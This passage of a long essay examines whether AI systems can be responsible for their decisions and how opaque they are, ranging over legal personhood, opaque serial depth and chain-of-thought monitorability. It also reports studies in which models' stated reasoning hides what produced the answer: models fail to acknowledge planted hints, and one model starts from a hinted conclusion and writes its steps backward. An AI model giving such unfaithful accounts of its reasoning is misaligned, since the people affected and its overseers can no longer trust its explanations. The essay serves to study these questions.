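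Philosophers debated a milder case after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring countries must differ. They used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had until then expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read one and see that it worked. Nobody could do that here, so in his view accepting the theorem meant accepting the result of a kind of experiment with a machine. He compared relying on the computer to the practice of imaginary Martian mathematicians who so admired a genius called Simon that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

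His point about experiments also applies to Alpöge's proof, since anyone who accepts it relies on software and hardware. But nobody has to trust Claude as the Martians trusted Simon. The kernel checks each step regardless of who wrote it, and Rubinstein has published scripts that let anyone repeat the checks. Surveyability can also change. The theorem was already just as proved four days before 25 November, when a 76,000-line version appeared that also passed Rubinstein's checks and that a determined specialist might read.

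The long version doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

### Whether models only continue text

Claude still produces its output one fragment at a time, so "continuing text" correctly describes the mechanism. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude from the mechanism that no genuine reasoning takes place, and that greater scale only makes a model more fluent. The proof is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Fluent but false mathematics is easy to write, and an error rate of one line in a million would have left about 17 errors in the proof's 17 million lines. Any one of them could have invalidated it.

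They can reply that, on their account, outputs can match the facts when an external mechanism constrains the model, as the Lean checker does. Someone who writes a proof in Lean can run the checker, repair what it rejects and try again. Alpöge also guided the work for months. However, a checker can only accept or reject steps, not suggest which of the countless permissible ones leads towards the theorem. Whatever chooses those steps well over such a long proof is doing much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. Expert guidance isn't always needed either. Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt each.

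The phrase "continuing text" also leaves out the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores outputs the model has generated and adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After this training, the most probable next fragment may not be the one a typical writer would have chosen.

But judgement, as Brandom describes it, also requires a speaker to commit herself, not just to find what follows from what. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) approaches this commitment through a puzzle noticed by the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining.

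The team made such sentences from 200 statements and asked 12 models whether what a speaker called Robin said made sense. The models usually found the sentences odder than ordinary ones but less odd than outright contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not vouching for it. With reasoning mode on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this version than in the first, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence, so they were not just reacting to the words.

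However, the models' answers about when someone could say such a sentence didn't match what they would have a speaker say in the same situations. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a known rule, and some models named Moore in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. A philosophy student might learn it the same way, but she also makes assertions outside class, and other people hold her to them.

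### Whether a system could be responsible

The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that people used to be able to hold accountable anything that could explain itself. Until recently, then, they had little reason to ask whether something that reasons can also be responsible.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models break this link. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own and have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about something for the agent itself, not only for people who interpret them. A thermometer reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer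 in this respect.

Sampling is the last step in producing a fragment of text. Suppose that after the words "The claim is" a model gives "refused" a probability of 0.7 and "approved" a probability of 0.3. If a program then picks at random, the same file may get a refusal one time and an approval the next. Keshet is right that this random pick is no more a choice between reasons than the judge's coin toss was. But engineers can switch the randomness off and always take the most likely fragment. If a model chooses at all, it does so in the computation that produces the probabilities, and facts about sampling don't settle whether that computation responds to reasons.

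So the argument depends on intrinsic intentionality. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it plays the causal role of a belief, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that behaving in the same way does not make a system's states meaningful to it, but a functionalist would deny this. In one conversation a model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without ever having to reconcile the two. This inconsistency is more useful evidence. Researchers can measure it, and it may vary from one system to the next.

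*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) tries to avoid questions about inner meaning. Sarma argues that norms can govern a system only if it treats some acts as forbidden whatever the gain, and stops when it is about to commit one. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback rules this out because it combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so more of one can always make up for less of another. But it doesn't follow that the trained system keeps making such trade-offs. Natural selection also works on a single measure, the number of surviving descendants, and it has produced people who would not betray a friend whatever they stood to gain.

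In the Utrecht doctoral thesis *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that present AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share in human forms of life. Graff also argues that nobody can properly attribute motivating reasons to them. If Graff is right, the explanation Baum and colleagues want Herbert to have, which cites the hiring system's reasons, would mislead him. Graff does think a system might respond properly to morally relevant facts within a limited domain.

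Jen Semler goes further in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). She imagines a team that builds a robot with every capacity morality requires but no experiences. She considers four capacities: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why an act is wrong. She argues that none of these depends on feeling anything. For example, believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, but a traveller still acts on that belief when she packs her passport.

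To respond to moral reasons, an agent must notice the relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the facts change. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. He responds to moral reasons if he treats the injury as a reason against the quick route and would take that route if nobody were in the way, whether or not the thought of injuring someone also distresses him.

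Semler then imagines a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a person but experiences nothing. After harming someone, it can explain why it acted and why the act was wrong, and it offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. She admits that the argument is speculative, since no such being exists, and that anyone who bases responsibility on emotions will resist it. She also excludes simple chatbots. Her conclusion is compatible with premise (3) as a claim about today's systems, but it counts against the idea that no machine could ever answer for what it does.

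### A limited kind of legal person

Lawmakers could make a system accountable without settling any of this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face penalties without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

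For AI agents without owners, Leibo and colleagues borrow from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is out of reach in another country, so courts let a claimant sue the ship itself. If nobody defends it, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court might likewise seize the money that an ownerless agent uses to pay for its servers. For agents with owners, Leibo and colleagues look to Roman law, in which a slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave to trade with, and the size of the fund limited the owner's liability. An AI agent could similarly be required to hold registered capital or insurance.

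Pope Leo XIV rejected this line of thought in October 2026. He told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

The Roman fund shows how that could happen. Suppose that the benefits office registers its agent as a legal person with a capital of £50,000, and the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 people who were each due £5,000. Together they have lost £5 million, and the fund covers 1% of that. A law could require the office to pay the rest, but then making the agent a legal person would have added little. The proposal makes most sense where no owner can be found, although a cap on liability would give some owners a reason to make themselves untraceable.

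### Blame, sanction and apology

An AI system could answer for its outputs only if the things people do to those who have wronged them would also work on it.

Blaming someone includes expecting them to consider the criticism, accept or dispute it, and act differently if it is sound. A user who tells a chatbot that it has misread her file may get an apology at once. But if nobody stores the exchange or retrains the model, it stays the same and may repeat the mistake with the next user. To be open to blame, a system would need a lasting memory and would have to change how it handles later cases only when the criticism is sound, because a system that gives way to every complaint isn't responding to reasons.

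Some purposes of sanctions are easy to achieve. An operator can shut down or correct a faulty agent, as an engineer can with a lift. Deterrence requires the agent to have something to lose, such as money or access to a network, and to adjust its conduct to avoid losing it. The agent must also be unable to escape by copying itself and acquiring new credentials, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a company that closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name. Even if an agent meets these conditions, it may not be possible to punish it if it cannot suffer, as Robert Sparrow has argued about autonomous weapons.

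An apology would be the hardest of the three. Suppose a language model has refused the claim of the man with the spinal condition and later writes to him, "I am sorry. I gave too little weight to your physiotherapist's diary." For this to be more than polite, the weight given to the diary must have made the difference to the decision, and the system may be unable to report correctly whether it did. The system must also treat such diaries differently in future claims, and somebody must pay the man his arrears. An agent with a memory and a bank account might one day manage all this. For now, the office would have to find out whether the model's explanation is true, change the system and send the money.

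## What opacity is and in which respects it is growing

Neither the caseworker nor the contractor's engineers could explain the claim's score of 0.31, but for different reasons. The caseworker had never seen the formula. The engineers had all of it and could repeat the calculation exactly, but could not say why the result was 0.31 and not 0.6. People call the model "opaque" in both situations, although disclosing the formula would not help the engineers, who already have it.

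### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers often start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could never know all of those elements. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run far more calculations than anyone could examine.

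Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that this leaves unclear which elements are relevant. If a climate scientist divides a simulation into a few large calculations, she can know the result of each, so the simulation is not opaque to her. If she divides it into single additions, she cannot know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This account fits the engineers better, since they can look up every number in the model without understanding the result.

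How opaque a model is also depends on what someone wants to know about it. The engineers can say how often the model agreed with past decisions. They can also find out what the claimant would have scored without his part-time job, by deleting the job from his data and running the model again. Neither answer explains what produced his score of 0.31.

Opacity also depends on time. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes it as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey the steps of a process "in a timely manner". Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that even the simplest computer calculation runs too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards. The time an explanation takes may therefore be a problem, even though the machine's speed is not. If the claimant has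 a month to appeal, an analysis that takes six months comes too late.

### Four sources and their remedies

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine learning. Humphreys mentions that opacity can also arise when a group divides its work so that no one person understands all of it. According to Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case. The benefits office could learn this by trying different remedies.

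Suppose the contractor refuses to release the model because it is a trade secret. The office renegotiates the contract, or a court orders disclosure, and the caseworker receives a file of several million numbers. The model is no longer secret, but she can't read the file. The office hires a statistician instead of sending her on a course.

The statistician reruns the claim with different answers. Changing only the answer about stairs raises the score from 0.31 to 0.35, and deleting only the part-time job raises it to 0.33. Making both changes raises it to 0.62, enough for an award. Neither fact explains the refusal by itself, and other combinations might matter as much. A form with 50 yes-or-no questions could be filled in more than a thousand trillion ways. As Peters (2022) explains in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, when factors interact in complex ways, people may be unable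 to trace an output to particular causes, even though anyone could compute the system's individual operations. More disclosure and more training would not help here.

Suppose the office switches to a simpler model, a points system with 12 questions, which may or may not be less accurate. The caseworker can then see that the man lost points for being in paid work. He says he left that job months ago. The entry came from a tax file, which a data firm had merged with the office's records on the assumption that the latest job listed was still current. Nobody at the office knew about this assumption, and the firm didn't know what the office used the entry for. To find this error, the office needs a record of where each entry came from and someone whose job is to trace it.

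Creel's account helps explain why publishing a program often achieves little. A person may know which rules a program follows, how the code carries them out, or what happened when it ran on a particular occasion with particular data. The claimant is asking about one run, so he also needs to know what data the office entered.

Even handwritten programs can baffle experts. Creel describes climate models that programmers have patched over the years with fixes that work but have no basis in theory. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes such opacity to poor software practice rather than to the limits of the human mind. Better engineering would help with patched code and the merged tax file, but tidying the code around a trained model would not make its millions of weights easier to interpret.

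### Measuring the unreadable steps

Researchers have begun to measure part of the opacity that comes from scale in language models. The usual kind of model chooses each token, or fragment of text, by running the text so far through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. These written steps are called its chain of thought, and people can read them, unlike the computation inside the layers.

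Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much step-by-step computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. They break the computation down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. If f is the function that the model computes between readable points, its depth is

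D(f) = min over C of (max over P of length(P)),

where C is any arrangement of simple operations that computes f, and P is any path through it from input to output. In other words, D(f) is the longest chain of steps in the arrangement that keeps this chain as short as possible. Arrangements of enormous size don't count, because a giant table of ready-made answers would make any computation look shallow. The model's *opaque serial depth* is the largest D(f) between readable points. Nobody can find the best arrangement for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

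Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that turns one number into another through two layers of four units.

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
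- The output multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose a system runs this network 1,000 times, feeding each result into the next run. The system's opaque serial depth depends on how often it produces something readable.

| Design | Longest stretch without readable text | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a readable token after every run | 1 run | 9 |
| Looped: writes a token after every four runs | 4 runs | 36 |
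| Latent reasoning: writes nothing until the end | 1,000 runs | 9,000 |
| Carries an unreadable memory from task to task | all runs since the memory began | no fixed limit |

### Depth in current models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights, of 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many weights but only 2.6 times the depth.

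Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a more specific test of what is readable. Tokens count as readable only if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and if its developers have not since added new ones or trained it to use the old ones as a code for something else. Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. By their method, the smallest Gemma 3 model has a depth of 1,954.

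No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this count, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would double depth only every three to four years. One of two outliers, Kimi-K3, is deeper than its size would suggest because of a change in how it carries information along the text, which they find somewhat concerning. In the other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and could not conceal any reasoning. They regard this as a flaw in their measure.

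The measure can also fail to detect opacity. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could calculate before training, so a model's depth stays the same even if training gradually turns its chain of thought into gibberish.

Outsiders have little information about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is nevertheless much less useful for monitoring than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They don't know why, but think greater depth may have contributed.

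### A model that revises whole blocks of text

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma fills a block with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Each revision passes to the next a readable draft and a set of numbers that people cannot read directly.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth under two assumptions. The depth is 608,016 if what passes between revisions is unreadable and 23,571 if it is readable, which are 28.6 and 1.1 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The higher figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions, but it normally stops after 12 to 16.

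To find out which figure was fairer, the team restricted the numbers to conveying only tokens that the model gave a probability above 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Across 800 user requests, more than 85 per cent of these tokens, even in the earliest revisions, matched or resembled a token at or near the same place in the final text. The numbers were mostly guesses at the eventual wording, which supports the lower figure. Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as deep, because nobody trained those numbers to correspond to anything people can read. Much as in Beisbart's disagreement with Humphreys, the answer depends on which elements one chooses to count.

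Being able to read every draft also doesn't mean knowing how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. It first put 9, filled in the reasoning further down, and then changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another task it had to continue a series of numbers but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it, so someone reading only the finished text would never see that digit.

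Even so, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well when the team tested how much a monitor could infer from each model's text about what had influenced its answers. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes blocks of text one after another, and the answers filled many blocks, so much of its reasoning passed through ordinary text.

### Reasoning that others can follow

Readable text may still be hard to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening sections of each chain and recorded when the weaker models could reach the right answer.

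GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81 per cent of its answers correct, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness to the weaker models. Across all 12, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate and ranked first for usefulness. The study did not compare models over time, and its readers were small models rather than people, so it cannot show that reasoning is becoming harder for a caseworker to follow.

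Researchers can sometimes recover reasoning that a model never writes down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied small models that pass internal states from step to step instead of text. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers translated a model's internal states into their most likely tokens, they found 30, then 40, then 70, the steps a person would write.

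They could recover the expected steps in 65 to 93 per cent of the arithmetic problems the models got right, depending on the model, but less often when the answer was wrong. This seriously limits the use of such tools in appeals, where the wrong decisions most need explaining.

### Which kinds of opacity have grown

The opacity that comes from scale has shrunk in one respect. A language model that writes out its reasoning gives people text to examine, though that text may not identify what produced the answer. The office's scoring model goes from the form to the 0.31 without producing any such text. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also read some of its internal states.

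In open models that reason in text, the amount of hidden sequential computation between tokens has grown slowly. A widespread move to latent reasoning would increase it abruptly, because a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps without writing them down becomes 1,000 times as deep. The volume of output has grown much faster than depth. Agents take more steps than their overseers can review, and the first machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for anyone to read.

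Some companies now also keep their models' reasoning secret. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the companies show users only summaries of what those models write before answering. If the benefits office used one of these models, the most useful record of how the model reached a refusal might be on a company's servers, where neither the caseworker nor the claimant could read it.

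Nobody outside the companies that make closed models knows how deep those models are. Depth also doesn't measure whether an office's staff understand its software or how many firms have handled a claimant's data. An office could measure that last kind of opacity itself by picking 100 refusals at random and counting how many its staff can trace back to the original records.

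## Whether stated reasons match what produced a decision, in machines and in people

Suppose the benefits office does switch to a language model, and the man with the spinal condition reads in his refusal letter that he lost his claim because he walks to the corner shop. He cannot tell from the letter whether the walk affected the decision. If the model would have refused him anyway, he may spend his whole appeal disputing a fact that made no difference.

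### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces the person reading it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain accurately how it reached that answer. It can also produce a convincing explanation that leaves out factors that mattered to the output.

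Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four criteria for a faithful chain of thought, or reasoning text.

- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was idle.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion comes from the stated steps and not from something else.
- *Completeness*: the text includes every factor that was critical to the outcome, though it need not describe every internal calculation.
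- *Soundness*: the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as those of logic or law.

The first three are close to the basis test for a grounded judgement, while soundness has more to do with support. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary but also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly. It makes more sense to leave soundness out. A letter revealing that the model marks down everyone with back pain would be faithful even though the reasoning is bad, and the claimant would very much want to see it.

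Since nobody can look up the true cause of an output, researchers test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the model again. The office could delete the sentence about his walk to the shop from the man's form. If the model now awards him the benefit, the walk made a difference. If it still refuses him, either the walk played no part or something else was enough to refuse him. The office should also change facts that the letter does not mention, such as his postcode. If one of those changes gets him the benefit, the letter left out something important.

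A single changed output proves little, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can change an output, and that some models still label a text positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling. Careful testers therefore run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often the outcome occurs.

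### Two ways to add 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by carrying. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, and the answer is 95.

Claude 3.5 Haiku described this method when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked how it had done the sum. But they had also traced the model's internal computation, and as Barez and colleagues report, it had used a different method. Some parts of the model calculated, while others worked like a lookup table, including one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". A method like this can reach the right answer. The rough sum puts the total near 96, and since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the total must be 95, the only number near 96 that ends in 5.

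The model's description correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but it poorly describes how the model reached that answer. Testing other sums might never reveal the mismatch, because the method the model describes and the one it uses usually give the same answer. This hardly matters for arithmetic, since anyone can check the carrying. A decision on a benefits claim has no such independent check, so it matters more whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced it.

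In another of Lindsey's examples, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps ending in 4, one of which gave a value of 0.8. The trace showed that the model had started from its conclusion, like the judge who tossed a coin and then wrote her opinion. It had chosen 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

### Planted hints

Researchers most often test a model's reasoning text by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint made the difference, and a complete explanation would mention it. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits using it.

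In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a subtler hint by arranging the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that place, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the order. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

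Barez and colleagues also estimated how often researchers rely on such text. They collected 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning, the latest from June 2025, and used GPT-4o to identify those whose main claims would fail if the text were unfaithful. GPT-4o picked out 21.7 per cent, but that figure may be too high. When a person classified 100 of the papers by hand, 10 that GPT-4o had picked out did not qualify. GPT-4o would be expected to pick out about 22 papers in a sample of that size, so nearly half of its picks may have been wrong. The team checked papers from high-stakes fields more carefully and found that 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots relied on reasoning text in this way.

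### Whether hint tests are too harsh

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model does many things at once, and any readable account of them has to leave something out.

Researchers gave hints to three small models, and the usual hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the explanations as unfaithful. They then ran two other tests on those explanations to see whether the answer changed. One replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots, and the other adjusted the model's weights so that it unlearned a single step of its reasoning. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these.

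Passing the test shows that the text, or a step in it, had some influence on the answer, but other factors may have influenced it too. The decision to refuse the man might depend on both his walk to the shop and his postcode. If the letter mentions only the walk, he misses what may be his best ground of appeal.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran the same questions many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance rose to almost 90 per cent for one model after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model had been leaving the hint out for brevity. But repetition alone can produce such a figure. If a model mentioned the hint only 13 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent, but the claimant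 receives only one letter. When the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside an option, extra attempts made little difference.

Still, they are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. They found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the reasoning text. For example, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for A, which may then lead it to answer A.

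Newer models do better on average, but their results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). How a model was trained mattered more than its size. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was only 53.9 per cent when the hint was an answer suggested by the user.

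Young also searched the texts for key words that would reveal a hint's influence. These appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning written before the answer but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An office that sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of these signs.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen's study and 59 per cent in another that Barez and colleagues cite. In a third study, it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

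### Causes that nobody planted

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which influence to look for. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* notes that a person's gender and ethnicity affect how a reasoning model rates their CV without appearing in the model's reasoning. If Herbert, the personnel manager, had read such reasoning about April, he would have found nothing wrong with it.

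Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that searches for such causes automatically.

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt to remove or alter a suspected cause, collects 30 new answers and counts how often the behaviour recurs. It runs between 5 and 15 of these experiments.
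4. A further check scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In response to one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies max by a random fraction between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, as the names "max" and "min" suggest. The agent then tried several edits, none of which changed how the function works.

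| Edit | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min as a and b | 3% |
| Rename them as upper and lower | 57% |
| Rename them as range and offset | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the program | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what max and min do | 73% |

Renaming the two values to a and b cut the errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, so the original names caused most of the errors. The rest of the program did not cause the error, since it persisted when that code was removed.

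Another investigation tested a model's stated reason. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Researchers want to find such causes by examining a model's internal states, without having to guess which edits to try. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this. One answers questions about the internal states, one describes them in ordinary language, and one breaks them into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The team scored it by how reliably it gave real causes a higher probability than false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.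 It scored 0.814 without the tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them. Two other predictors did no better with the tools, and one of these predictors did clearly worse with two of the tools.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. In 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the output of the tool that writes descriptions included the connection only three times. Such tools have helped in other studies, where researchers had deliberately trained a model to behave oddly. They might also do better if they could alter the internal states, but the team ruled this out because it would come too close to running the experiment. For ordinary behaviour, changing the prompt and observing the result was more useful, and a full investigation cost only one or two dollars.

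### A refused loan

Many opaque models, such as the one that produced the score of 0.31, write no reasons. Developers can attach a second program that explains the outputs with a simpler formula, often called a surrogate. Two well-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

Suppose a 24-year-old woman applies for a loan. The bank's model scores applicants out of 100, and the bank lends to those who score at least 75. She would have scored 80, but the model takes 40 points off anyone who both started a job recently and lives in a district called Northside, so she scores 40 and the bank refuses her. Nobody at the bank knows the model makes this deduction.

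LIME makes altered copies of her application, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the scores. It normally gives more weight to copies most like the original, but the idea is easier to see with four versions that count equally.

| New job | Northside | Model's score | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40 | 50 |
| Yes | No | 80 | 70 |
| No | Yes | 80 | 70 |
| No | No | 80 | 90 |

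The weighted sum that fits best starts at 90 and takes off 20 points for the new job and 20 for Northside.

SHAP uses a method from game theory. It starts from a reference applicant, here one with neither feature and a score of 80, and adds the woman's features one at a time. If it adds the new job first, the score stays at 80, and adding Northside then lowers it by 40. If it adds Northside first, the score stays at 80 until the job lowers it by 40. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the possible orders, so it again attributes a loss of 20 points to each.

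From either explanation, she would conclude that more time in her job would add 20 points to her score, which is not enough for a loan. In fact, either more time in her job or moving house would raise her score to 80. The model never deducted 20 points for anything. Both methods rationalise the refusal, in the sense that they present two separate considerations with moderate weights, as if a careful lender had balanced them, when the model had applied one crude rule to people from one district.

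A surrogate can also point to the wrong factor. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, where ethnicity, age and criminal history are correlated in the records. A simple model of its outputs might use age instead and still predict most of them correctly. At the bank, if most applicants with new jobs are young, a formula fitted to past decisions might give the woman's age as the reason for her refusal. LIME can avoid this mistake by varying age separately, since changing only her age would leave her score at 40.

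The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. That seems too strong for the woman's case, because "the model takes 40 points off people in Northside with new jobs" is short and accurate. But a real model may combine hundreds of features in this way, and a simple weighted sum cannot express even one such combination. Rudin would prefer people to use models simple enough to understand without a second program.

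### Reasons for choices that people never made

It may be unfair to criticise machines when their stated reasons don't match what produced a decision, if people are no better at explaining their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their decisions.

Petter Johansson and colleagues later demonstrated this in an experiment. They asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness* and the sincere invention of reasons *confabulation*.

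Barez and colleagues mention a related finding about patients whose brain halves could no longer communicate. The half that controls language would explain actions that the other half had started, although it had no access to their cause.

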